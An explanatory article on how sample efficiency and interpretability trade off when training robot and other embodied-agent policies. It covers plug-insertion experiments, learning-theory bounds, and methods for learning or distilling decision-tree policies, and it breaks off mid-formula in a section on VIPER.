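# The trade-off between sample efficiency and interpretability in training embodied AI agents

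## How robots learn, what data costs and what it means to inspect a policy

An embodied agent is a system that senses and acts in a physical or simulated world, such as a robot arm, a self-driving car or a video game character. Engineers increasingly train such agents with machine learning instead of programming their behaviour by hand. They want the training to be sample-efficient, meaning that it reaches a given level of performance with little data, because data from physical machines is slow and expensive to collect. They also want the trained agent to be interpretable, meaning that a person can read or check what it has learned. These aims often seem to conflict, since many methods that learn from little data store what they learn in neural networks, whose weights mean nothing to a reader. How much the aims really conflict depends a good deal on what counts as data and what counts as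 readable.

### Inserting a plug

*Event2Reward* (2026) includes a test in which a robot arm has to push a plug into a socket. The arm starts with the plug in its gripper, lines it up and pushes. A human operator judges whether the attempt succeeded, which requires the plug to sit fully in the socket. The task is awkward because a slight misalignment jams the plug against the rim.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot arm on a version of plug insertion that starts about 15 cm from the socket. At every time step, the control program receives images from two wrist cameras and the arm's own readings of position, velocity, force and gripper opening. These make up the state (strictly an observation, since the cameras never show everything). The program then outputs an action, which here is a small shift and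 rotation of the gripper. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, in this case a neural network. An attempt, or episode, ends on success or after 300 steps. The reward, a number that scores the outcome, is 1 if the plug went in and 0 otherwise.

In reinforcement learning the agent finds a policy by trial and error, and the aim is to collect as much reward as possible. Hassani, Hallaji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard measure, the discounted return:

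G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.97. An insertion that takes 54 steps is then worth about 0.2 at the start and one that takes 99 steps about 0.05, so a faster insertion scores higher even though the reward has no term for speed.

A value function predicts this return. The most useful version, Q(s, a), is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. With accurate Q-values, choosing well is simply a matter of taking the action with the highest one. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, improves the estimates after each step:

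Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets how far each update moves the old estimate. Suppose all estimates start at zero and α is 0.5. There is no signal to learn from until the plug first goes in. That success gives the final push a value of 0.5 and changes nothing else. On the second success along the same path, the move before it gets 0.5 × 0.97 × 0.5, or about 0.24. Value moves back one step per success, so in this basic version a 54-step path needs 54 successes before its first move has any value. Practical systems do much better because they replay stored steps many times and because a neural network applies what it learned in one state to similar ones. Rare reward is still a large part of why reinforcement learning needs so much data.

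Imitation learning doesn't use a reward. Instead, a person steers the arm through the task, and the robot learns from the recording. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats this as an ordinary prediction problem. It adjusts the network to minimise the squared difference between its output and what the person did, summed over every recorded step. Kernbach, Bargmann and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly*, applied this method to assembling a connector in a car door. They recorded 300 demonstrations in 68 minutes, and the resulting networks succeeded in all 90 test attempts. The average success rate across several connector shapes was 92.8%.

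In behaviour cloning, errors compound because a small error moves the plug to a position that no demonstration covered, where the network's prediction is worse. The demonstrations also set an upper bound on the policy's performance, as *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) notes. Reinforcement learning can produce a policy that outperforms the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues gave their system a clumsy 99-step demonstration, and the trained policy inserted the plug in 54 steps.

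### What the data costs

A robot cannot practise faster than real time. Practice also requires hardware, operators or automated pipelines, maintenance, safety supervision and repeated resets, according to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026). A reset returns the scene to its starting state, for example by pulling a plug back out after each successful insertion. Engineers can sometimes script this. In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a programmed motion takes the arm back to the start after every connector insertion, so trials repeat without a person. Resets are harder to script when an object has rolled out of reach.

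*Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) recorded the time, joint travel (a stand-in for wear) and calls for human help that each attempt required on a small home-built arm. The arm moved a cube into a tray and back out, so that each task reset the other. In the first session, failed attempts took up 56% of the time the policies were running. In later sessions, about a quarter of all robot time went on returning the arm to its home position and waiting for the camera-based check of the result. These proportions come from one cheap arm and one cube and will differ elsewhere, but a count of attempts would not have shown them. Hours of recorded motion also understate the time spent collecting data. In *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026), one session of 200 cable-routing episodes took about 5.2 hours and produced 104 minutes of recorded motion.

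The word "data" can refer to four different resources. Robot trials are attempts that the robot makes under its own policy. Demonstrations are complete performances of the task by a person. Human labels and corrections are smaller contributions, such as marking an attempt as a failure or taking over for a few seconds when the arm goes wrong (an intervention). Pretraining data is what the network was trained on before it was trained on the current task. *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) uses that figure for the gap between the internet-scale data behind large language models and the data that exists for robots.

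A single system can draw on all four. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, which starts from an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The system's success detector typically learns from 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples. An operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. Finally, the robot practises, usually for 1 to 2.5 hours, while the operator corrects it. The headline training time covers only this last stage. HIL-SERL achieved 100% success at inserting a memory card, compared with 29% for behaviour cloning.

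To illustrate how much the choice of budget matters, suppose three teams each train a robot arm to insert plugs with a 95% success rate. The numbers in this example are invented but realistic.

| Method | Robot trials | Demonstrations | Labels or corrections | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning from scratch | 0 | 300 | 0 | none |
| Reinforcement learning from one demonstration | 400 | 1 | 600 labelled images | 1 million photographs |
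| Adapting a large pretrained robot model | 0 | 20 | 0 | 500,000 demonstrations of other tasks |

If a demonstration takes 15 seconds including the reset, the first team ties up a person and the arm for 75 minutes. At 20 seconds a trial, the second team uses the arm for more than two hours but needs a person only to record one demonstration and label the images. The third team finishes in five minutes, provided that someone else has already collected half a million demonstrations. Models of this third kind that turn camera images and an instruction into movements are called vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Each method uses little of one resource but far more of another, and there is no fixed way to convert between them. Telrandhe and Sharma propose a scheduler that scores an attempt by what the robot gains from it minus a weighted sum of time, joint travel and interventions, and they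 let the operator set the weights.

Published comparisons need the same care. Liu and colleagues' method succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts at plug insertion after one demonstration and eight minutes of practice. SERL, the predecessor of HIL-SERL, scored 0 out of 50 with 20 demonstrations and the same practice time, and behaviour cloning with 20 demonstrations scored 2. HIL-SERL also needed eight minutes, but with 20 demonstrations and a person on hand throughout. The new method gets so much from one demonstration by using it to correct the robot's movements. When the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the relevant stretch of the recorded path, a motion planner brings it back, and when the arm gets stuck near the socket, it retreats and replays the recorded segment.

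That is a real saving in demonstrations and operator time, though the counts somewhat overstate it. People still had to annotate the rewards, pick the recovery points on the path and tune the distances. In the main comparison, the socket and starting position stayed fixed. In *SERL* (2024), a team at a second university reached 100 out of 100 on a peg-insertion task after 19 minutes, also from 20 demonstrations. The part and robot were different, but the result suggests that SERL may have scored zero here because the eight-minute cut-off was too short. The reverse trade-off is also common. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) presents a method that needs few demonstrations, but acknowledges that the practice stage remains "reset-dependent and interaction-intensive".

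The spread of starting positions can matter more than anything else. On a simulated task of fitting a nut over a peg, Ankile and colleagues found that one reinforcement learning algorithm reached 84% success when the nut started in a narrow strip and the peg stayed put, and 0% when both could start almost anywhere on the table. They also warn that robot-learning papers measure training differently. Some report time steps and others episodes, and "training time" may or may not include resets. A sample-efficiency figure means little without the task, the spread of starting positions and the training budget.

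### What it means to read a policy

Interpretability is harder to define than data use. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) point out that the field has no agreed definition. They build on simulatability, an idea that most researchers do accept, which is how easily a person can work out by hand what a policy will do in a given situation. Following the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, they distinguish the effort of computing a single action from the effort of reading the whole policy.

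A policy can fit one of these senses and not the other. An insertion policy might be a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the sideways force above 3 newtons?". A tree twelve questions deep can have 4,096 endings. Anyone can trace one decision through it in a minute, but nobody would want to read all of it. A tiny neural network, by contrast, might fit on half a page. Kohler and colleagues measure each sense with its own proxy, and the ranking of trees and networks changes with the proxy. Some authors apply the word to explanations instead of models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses it to mean how far an explanation helps someone predict a model's outputs, so even an unreadable network could qualify if its explanation were good enough.

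*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025), which reviews more than 250 papers, distinguishes two broad ways to understand a policy, intrinsic and post-hoc. An intrinsically interpretable policy takes a form that people can read directly, such as a set of rules, a short decision tree, an equation or a program. With post-hoc interpretation, engineers can train any network and then apply tools to it, for instance to show which parts of the camera image most affected the output. This lets them use any learning method, which looks attractive when data is scarce, but the explanation is separate from the policy and can be wrong about it. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) cites several results suggesting that popular post-hoc tools "can be fragile and misleading".

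Distillation trains a small model to copy a larger one. Someone who inspects the small model sees the robot's actual policy if that model controls the robot, but only an approximation of it if the original network stays in control.

Besides the policy, some agents learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next given an action. A person might want to check whether it correctly predicts how a jammed plug behaves. The reward is also worth inspecting because it defines what the agent is trained to achieve. Telrandhe and Sharma used a hand-written rule to judge success from camera images, and found that a cube in mid-air could appear to be in the tray. They then also required the cube to stay within 6 pixels for 15 frames. This fix required no understanding of the networks that moved the arm and revealed nothing about them.

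People inspect policies mainly to find the cause of a fault, to check behaviour before use and to correct it. Finding the cause of a fault takes more data when the policy is unreadable. Kernbach and colleagues noticed that when a network received only the current readings, the arm often touched the socket and then stayed still until time ran out. They suspected that the network had learned the average of a back-and-forth searching motion, which is zero. Giving the network a longer history of readings raised the success rate, so this explanation is plausible. But nobody could confirm it by looking inside the network, and each history length they tried took another 90 test attempts on the real arm.

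Kohler and colleagues illustrate checks before use with a simulated lunar lander. A solver can search for any state close to the ground in which the policy would push the craft downwards. If none exists, the policy cannot fail in that way, which no number of successful test landings could prove. In their tests on neural networks, such proofs took far longer as the policies grew. Correction is the most direct use. An engineer who finds a bad force threshold in a decision tree can change the number, while the usual remedy for a network is more training, which requires more data.

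### Data needed, final performance and readability

Discussions of this trade-off often conflate three quantities: how much data a method needs to reach a set level, how well it performs in the end, and how easily a person can read the result. The car-door connector shows why they should be kept separate. Kernbach's group had earlier hand-written a rule-based search routine that succeeded 76.7% of the time overall. It needed engineers to tune it but no demonstrations, and anyone could read its steps. The trained networks eventually performed better, but they did not all beat the routine until they had 200 demonstrations. An engineer with 20 demonstrations could reasonably choose differently from one with 300, and comparing only final scores would not show why.

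Much of the literature compares readability with performance but leaves out data. In one careful example, Kohler and colleagues distilled networks that others had already trained into roughly 40,000 small policies, then compared the policies' reward with their readability. On the lunar lander, policies could become more readable up to a point without losing reward. On the video game Pong, only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game. On Seaquest, a game whose state has 180 numbers, none of the small policies succeeded. These results are evidence against the blanket claim that readable policies perform worse.

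These comparisons leave open whether a readable policy takes more data to learn. The original networks were already trained, so neither axis includes the data used to train them. A four-line program copied from a network that trained for a million steps required those million steps, plus whatever the copying used. A direct test would fix the task and the target success rate, train a readable and an unreadable policy from scratch, and count what each used from every budget. Such tests are much scarcer than plots of reward against readability, and when a paper reports that readability involved no trade-off, the claim is usually about reward.

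## How limiting a model's form changes the data it needs

Few studies have directly compared readable policies with unreadable ones, but learning theory suggests what such comparisons might find. Requiring a policy to be a short decision tree rules out almost every policy that a neural network could express. This can reduce the data needed, because choosing from a smaller set of policies takes fewer examples, but the best policy may be among those ruled out.

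### Approximation error and estimation error

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, get round the lack of an agreed definition of interpretability by treating it as a constraint. They take the set of all models that a learning algorithm could return, suppose that someone has marked the readable ones, and let the algorithm choose only among those. The error of the model it chooses then has two parts:

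total error = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the set the algorithm can choose from, and more data does not reduce it. Estimation error is the gap between that best model and the one the algorithm picks using its training data. Restricting the set to readable models raises approximation error or leaves it unchanged, because the best readable model can at most equal the best model overall. The restriction usually lowers estimation error, because a smaller set contains fewer bad models that happen to fit the training examples.

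The hand-written search routine for the car-door connector was in effect a set containing only one model. More data could not lower its failure rate, but the routine had no estimation error, which helps explain why some of the networks needed 200 demonstrations to beat it.

With plentiful data, estimation error is close to zero for both sets of models, so any difference in accuracy comes almost entirely from approximation error. With little data, a model from the readable set can be more accurate. For example, a readable policy might outperform a network after 20 demonstrations but do worse after a million training steps. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and readability can occur.

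### A worked bound

Suppose a robot learns to copy an expert from n demonstrations, each consisting of one state and the expert's action in that state. Suppose also that the set of candidate policies, H, is finite and that one candidate matches the expert in every state. The algorithm returns any candidate that agrees with the expert on all n demonstrations.

The danger is that a bad candidate passes this test by luck. A candidate that disagrees with the expert in more than a fraction ε of states passes one random example with probability below 1 − ε. It passes n independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are no more than |H| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them passes is at most |H|e^(−εn). Requiring this to be no larger than δ and solving for n gives

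n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A decision tree of depth 3 has 7 questions and 8 endings. With 20 yes/no features and 4 possible actions, there are at most 20⁷ × 4⁸ such trees, or about 84 trillion. The natural logarithm of that number is 32.1. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives (32.1 + 3.0) / 0.05, or about 700 examples. With that many examples, we can be 95% confident that the learned tree disagrees with the expert in at most 5% of states.

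A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2^320,000 possible settings, for which the same calculation gives about 4.4 million examples, some 6,000 times as many. Most of the difference comes from size, though, since the calculation already gives about 360,000 examples for trees of depth 12.

The assumption of a perfect candidate favours the trees, because few experts behave exactly like a tree with seven questions. Without it, the best one can ask is that the learned tree be nearly as good as the best tree. A standard version of the bound for this case has ε² in the denominator:

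n ≥ 2(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / ε²

For the depth-3 trees this comes to about 28,600 examples, 40 times the earlier figure, and the resulting tree may still be a poor copy of the expert. Dziugaite and colleagues warn that if the large set contains a nearly perfect model and the set of readable models does not, slower learning can cancel the advantage of having fewer models to choose from.

### Where the bound misleads

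Both figures are upper limits. That many examples would guarantee success even in the worst case, but a learner may succeed with far fewer. The gap is large for networks. Kernbach's group trained networks on 68 minutes of demonstrations, which would be about 400,000 examples if the arm logged 100 readings a second. That is less than a tenth of the bound for a network with only 10,000 weights.

One reason is that counting weight settings is a crude way to measure what a network can do. Storing the same weights at 64 bits would double the figure to 8.9 million, although the network would behave almost identically. Many different settings also produce the same policy. For an infinite set, such as all upright rectangles on a page, ln|H| is infinite and the bound is useless, according to lecture notes from the University of Washington. A different argument shows that about 350 examples are enough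 to learn such a rectangle to the same standard.

The other reason is that the bound covers every candidate that fits the data, including the worst. Training tends to find networks that vary smoothly between the examples, and these often do well on new states. Dziugaite and colleagues note that the model an algorithm returns may do much better than the worst case, and that a huge set of models can have a small effective capacity on the data that occur in practice. The ratio of 6,000 is therefore not an estimate of how much less data a robot would need if it used a tree.

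For robots, the bound can also be too optimistic because it assumes that each example is drawn independently from the states the policy will later face. In the plug-insertion system that learned from one demonstration, a trained policy took 54 steps per attempt, so 13 attempts would supply the 700 examples. But consecutive steps are nearly identical, and attempts from the same starting position follow much the same path. As evidence about new situations, the 700 examples may be worth closer to 13 independent examples than to 700.

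The policy's own actions also determine which states come next. A tree that errs in 5% of steps would complete 54 steps without an error only about 6% of the time, even if its errors were independent. Raising that to 95% requires an ε of about 0.001, or roughly 37,000 examples by the formula. Many errors are harmless, but they can also compound, and the 5% figure does not apply in states the expert never visited. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning from fixed datasets. DAgger partly remedies it by letting the learner act and having the expert label the states it reaches. Kohler and colleagues got better small policies from DAgger than from behaviour cloning in most of their tests.

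### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She works mainly on predictions about people and infrastructure. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, but on data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences did about equally well.

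In her own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms came within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset, but reading the models improved the predictions by exposing errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. In robotics, a readable policy might similarly reveal a faulty force sensor before anyone collects another hundred demonstrations with it.

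Rudin limits the claim to structured data with meaningful features, and accepts that readable models can take more computation and expertise to build. Dziugaite and colleagues give an extreme case in which the readable form needs less data but more computation. Their example uses rules of the form "A or B or C", where each part is a list of conditions that must all hold. With 20 yes/no features, the counting bound for such rules is about 1,400 examples. However, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can reliably find a good rule of this form in reasonable time as the number of features grows. An algorithm can quickly find an equivalent rule in a much longer form, but the bound for that form is about 890,000 examples.

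A simple model is often good enough because many datasets admit a large number of very different models with about the same accuracy, as Rudin, Zhong and colleagues observe in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024). Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect. On a dataset of loan defaults, an eight-layer neural network was right 72.2% of the time, and a decision tree with seven leaves was right about 72% of the time. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) locates the trade-off in cases where none of the accurate models is interpretable. The larger the set of accurate models, the less likely this is.

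The mathematical version of the argument assumes that for every complicated model, there is a simple one that behaves almost identically. If so, a large enough set of good models must contain simple ones. A critic could fairly object that this conclusion depends largely on the assumption, which amounts to saying that approximation error is small.

### The argument from noisy data

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes that there are so many good models because of noise, meaning that the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. For example, two people with identical records may behave differently after leaving prison.

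The argument has four steps. First, noise makes a model's measured error more variable. If a model is wrong 5% of the time and chance flips 20% of the labels, the model will appear wrong 23% of the time, and the variance of its error on a single example will rise from about 0.05 to 0.18. Second, results on the training examples become a worse guide to results on new ones. Third, an analyst who tests on held-out data notices this and switches to a simpler set of models. Fourth, a larger share of the models in the simpler set comes close to the best one, so an even simpler model is more likely to be accurate enough.

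Semenova and colleagues prove the fourth step for decision trees under certain assumptions, and their measurements of trees and linear models on 19 datasets agree with it. They acknowledge that the link between noise and the number of good models rests mostly on experiments. The argument is about estimation error. Noise increases the data a complicated model needs, so a simple one loses little accuracy at a given sample size. With much more data, the complicated model could become more accurate again.

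How far this argument applies to robots depends on their inputs. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) classes computer vision as a problem without noise, because a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, and accepts that complex neural networks dominate there. The argument is therefore unlikely to hold for a policy that works from camera images, and more likely to hold for one that works from a few force and position readings.

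The effect of limiting a model's form also depends on what the robot copies. A trained network normally gives the same action every time it receives the same state, so its labels contain no noise. Rudin and colleagues expect a trade-off in this situation, where someone approximates an existing model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) finds no scientific evidence for a general trade-off but excludes the calculation of deterministic functions, so this finding does not cover distilling a network into a tree.

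Human demonstrators vary, but that doesn't always favour a simpler model. In the connector demonstrations, they searched back and forth, so similar readings came with opposite movements. Giving the model a longer history of readings helped, which suggests that the apparent noise came from missing information and that the model needed a more complicated input.

### A short tree for any maze

In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) study an agent that moves in unit steps around k box-shaped obstacles in d dimensions to reach a goal. They prove, without relying on noise, that a decision tree of depth O(log k + 2^d) can represent an optimal policy. The number of linear tests per decision therefore grows at most in proportion to log k + 2^d. Each test compares a weighted sum of the agent's coordinates with a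 threshold.

In two dimensions, the construction extends every edge of every obstacle into a line across the maze and adds a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. A shortest path can always be rerouted, without getting longer, to run between points where these lines cross. There are only about 4k² such points, and a standard algorithm computes the shortest distance from each to the goal. The tree first finds which lines the agent is between by repeatedly halving the list of lines. It then compares the crossing points around the agent, at most four, and picks the one on the shortest route.

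With 10 obstacles, there are up to 21 lines in each direction. Finding the agent's cell takes about 5 questions per direction and comparing four points takes 3 more, so a decision takes around 13 questions. With 1,000 obstacles, a decision takes only about 25 questions, but the lines divide the maze into as many as 4 million cells. Each cell has its own branch of the tree, so the tree is far too large to read.

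Mansour and colleagues measure complexity by depth alone, and Kohler and colleagues object that Mansour's group calls the policy interpretable simply because it is a tree. User studies have found trees with weighted sums harder to understand than ordinary trees. Even an ordinary tree can mislead someone who treats the conditions along a branch as the reasons for an action. *No silver bullet* shows that such explanations can be highly redundant. For example, a branch might include "the gripper is closed" when the action would have been the same with the gripper open.

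The theorem is also less useful for robot arms than for floor plans. A gripper's position and orientation have six dimensions, so the tree might have to compare 64 points before each choice, and real obstacles rarely form neat boxes in that space. More importantly for data, the algorithm starts with a complete map and computes the policy from the obstacles' coordinates, without learning from trials. The proof establishes that a tree of modest depth can have zero approximation error in a maze, but not how many collisions a robot would need to learn that tree.

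### Data savings without readability

The counting bound depends only on the number of candidate policies, not on their form. If someone chose 84 trillion networks at random before training, the bound would be the same 700 examples as for the depth-3 trees, provided that one of the networks matched the expert, which is very unlikely. A restriction saves data when it removes many policies but keeps a good one, and it can do this without making the remaining policies easier to read.

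Symmetry is a practical example. If someone turns a tabletop scene by 90 degrees, the correct movement turns with it. An ordinary network may have to learn the task again for each orientation. An equivariant network's structure guarantees that turning the input turns the output by the same amount, so what it learns in one orientation applies to the others.

Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much symmetry reduces the number of robot trials needed. They merge states that differ only by a symmetry, which leaves a smaller problem whose best policy also solves the original. The standard bound on the number of poor episodes during learning grows with the numbers of states, actions and states that can follow an action. Their bound divides each of these by the number of symmetric copies. With four rotations, that could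 shrink the bound by a factor of 64 (4 × 4 × 4). This seems optimistic for an ordinary tabletop, because a rotation moves the state and the action together, so it can merge state-action pairs only in groups of four. Even a fourfold reduction would cut two hours of practice to 30 minutes.

The network remains opaque. If the symmetry forces weights to be equal in groups of four, a network with 10,000 weights has only 2,500 free ones. The counting bound then falls from 4.4 million examples to 1.1 million, but 2,500 unlabelled numbers are no easier to interpret than 10,000. It is useful for an inspector to know that the robot will treat a rotated scene as it treats the original, but it is still just as hard to discover why the robot chose the movement.

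Building in a symmetry that the task lacks can also raise approximation error. Rotating a scene about a vertical axis does not change the direction of gravity relative to the scene, but tipping it on its side does. An arm near a joint limit may also be unable to make the rotated movement. A network that must treat such cases alike cannot represent the right policy, however many trials it gets.

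## Training small readable policies directly or by copying a neural network

By the counting bound, about 700 independent examples are enough to choose a good tree from the 84 trillion of depth 3, but testing every tree would take more than two and a half years at a million trees per second. Trees of depth 5 would still fit on a page, but there are about 4 × 10⁵⁹ of them. Practical methods therefore take shortcuts in the search, and most of these use far more data than the bound suggests.

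### Why trees are hard to search

Gradient descent trains a neural network by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would change the error, then moving all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. This doesn't work on an ordinary decision tree. Suppose an insertion policy tests whether the sideways force is above 3 newtons. Raising the threshold to 3.01 changes nothing unless a recorded reading falls between the two values, and then the action for that state switches all at once. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for adjusting the threshold. The choice of which reading to test has no slope either, because force and position are separate options with nothing in between.

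The standard alternative is CART, an algorithm from 1984 that builds a tree from the top down. It picks the question that best separates the examples by their labels, splits the examples by the answer and repeats this on each part. Marton (2026) points out in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that choosing the best question at each step often leads to a worse tree overall. Suppose the arm should move left when exactly one of two contact sensors is on. The state of one sensor alone doesn't help predict the action, so CART has no basis for asking about either one first, even though two levels of questions would get every case right.

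CART also needs examples labelled with the correct action. Reinforcement learning supplies only rewards, and you can't tell from a successful insertion which of its 54 moves were good.

Engineers can avoid both problems if they have a complete description of a small environment, with every state and the probability of every transition. OMDT, the method in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), writes the tree and the environment as one large optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. A solver finds the tree of a given size with the highest return. This becomes very slow as the environment grows, so *SPOT* (2025) breaks the problem into smaller ones, alternately evaluating the current tree and improving it. Neither method needs robot trials, but few engineers have such a description for a task like inserting a plug that scrapes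 against its socket.

### Treating each question as an action

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) proposes learning trees with ordinary deep reinforcement learning by adding questions to the list of actions. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of states, actions and rewards.) Suppose the arm has two readings, force and height, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. At first the policy receives only the widest bounds, 0 to 1 for both. It can then choose the question "Is the force above 0.5?", and if the answer is yes, the bounds on force narrow to 0.5 to 1. It can choose another question or move the arm, and moving resets the bounds. Each question gives a smaller reward than the best real action, which favours short trees. After training, engineers read off the tree by looking up what the policy does with the widest bounds, then following each possible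 answer.

This is difficult because the policy must act without seeing the readings. A jammed plug and a plug in free space produce identical bounds until the policy queries a reading, so the problem is partially observable. Agents usually cope with this by remembering earlier observations or by acting partly at random, but a tree allows neither, because each node must always hold the same query or action.

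Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023), in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, tested how much this matters on seven toy problems. Each had 16 data points with two features, and a tree of depth 2 could classify all of them correctly. Each question in a tree had to halve a feature's range, so only 128 full trees of that depth were possible. Two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, run five times on each problem, did not consistently find the best tree, even though their value networks had access to the hidden features during training. By replacing the networks with exact tables, the team traced the failure mainly to the networks' approximation errors.

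They also found a fix that turns the search back into a fully observable problem, which standard methods can solve. The fix works only for classification, where an answer has no effect on the next example. It doesn't work for robots because their actions affect the next state.

### Training the tree itself

Another approach is to make the tree soft so that gradient descent can train it. Each question in a soft tree uses a weighted sum of all the readings, and the answer is a probability instead of a yes or no. Every path through the tree then contributes to the action, and small changes to the weights have small effects. A soft tree is barely more readable than a network, so engineers harden it after training by keeping one reading per question and rounding the answers. If a question gave a weight of 0.6 to force and 0.5 to position, hardening removes the position reading, which had nearly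 half of the question's total weight.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) measured how much hardening a soft tree lowers its score. On a pendulum swing-up task, where 0 is a perfect score, a soft tree scored −310 and its hardened version −1,343. On balancing a pole on a cart, hardening lowered the score from a perfect 500 to 128.

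SYMPOL keeps the tree hard throughout training: when the policy acts, each question tests one reading against one threshold and gives a yes or no. The algorithm treats the answer as smooth only when it calculates the gradient. With a threshold of 3.0 and a reading of 3.2, the smooth answer is 0.55, which rounds up to yes. The slope of the smooth curve at that point is about 0.25, so training can still adjust the threshold. The gradient is not strictly correct, but engineers end up reading exactly the tree that the algorithm trained.

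Hard trees are unstable to train because changing a question near the top can send most states down a different branch. SYMPOL compensates by collecting more steps before each update as training proceeds, up to 128 times as many at the end as at the start.

Marton and colleagues gave every method 1 million steps per task, which makes theirs one of the few comparisons between readable and unreadable policies trained from scratch on the same amount of data. Higher scores are better in every row:

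| Task | Neural network | SYMPOL tree | Tree copied from the network | Soft tree | Soft tree after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 500 | 500 | 476 | 500 | 128 |
| Two-link swing-up | −72 | −80 | −75 | −77 | −205 |
| Hill climbing in a car | 95 | 94 | 96 | −4 | −10 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 | −310 | −1,343 |
| Lunar lander | 241 | −57 | −150 | −124 | −221 |

On the first three tasks, the readable tree performed about as well as the network. On the lunar lander, where a score of 200 counts as solved, the network reached that score and no tree came close. This is probably because landing depends on combinations of readings, such as tilt together with rate of rotation, while each question in a SYMPOL tree tests only one reading. Marton and colleagues accept that trees may not suit tasks governed by physical relationships like these.

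Readable policies do better in grid worlds. In one where the agent has to find a gap in a wall of lava, SYMPOL scored 0.953 and the neural network scored 0.760 after the same number of steps. This is direct evidence that a readable policy can save data when the important facts are ones like "there is lava ahead". However, the step count leaves out tuning. For each method, the team compared the rewards from 60 settings, which could have taken up to 60 million more steps per task.

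DTPO, from Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, gets round the missing gradient in a different way. It starts with a single leaf (an ending of the tree) that gives every action the same probability, and then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps.
2. Use a value network to estimate whether each action turned out better or worse than expected.
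3. Calculate how the action probabilities should change in each visited state. This gradient is available because it concerns the tree's outputs and not its questions.
4. Fit a completely new tree to the adjusted probabilities with a CART-style algorithm, and keep it if it scores better on the training objective.

Every tenth round, the algorithm tests a version of the tree that always takes the most probable action, and it returns the best one at the end. The value network is unreadable, but engineers discard it after training, so the final policy contains no network.

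Step 4 explains much of why DTPO needs so much data. A neural network keeps what it has learned in its weights, so a small batch of new experience can adjust it slightly. DTPO grows a new tree every round and loses whatever the latest batch doesn't cover. It therefore needs large batches, and Vos and Verwer recommend 50,000 steps per batch for harder tasks. Their main experiments used 1,500 batches of 10,000 steps, or 15 million steps in total. A robot arm that takes 10 actions a second would need about 17 minutes of continuous motion for each batch and about 17 days for all of them.

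### Copying a network step by step

Distillation gets the missing labels from a trained network, called the teacher. The simplest version runs the teacher, records the states it visits and the actions it takes, and fits a tree to them with CART. This is behaviour cloning with a network in place of the human demonstrator, so errors compound in the same way.

DAgger fixes this by training the tree on states that the tree itself reaches. Engineers fit a first tree to the teacher's own attempts, then run that tree and record the states it reaches. The teacher labels each state with the action it would have taken. The algorithm adds these examples to the old ones, fits a new tree to all of them and repeats. Each label takes a human teacher's attention, but a network can label a million states in seconds. The method still requires additional environment steps, because the tree has to act to reach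 those states.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, improved on DAgger with an algorithm called VIPER. (The underlying idea, without the parts specific to trees, is Q-DAgger.) DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad, although some matter far more than others. VIPER gives each state a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

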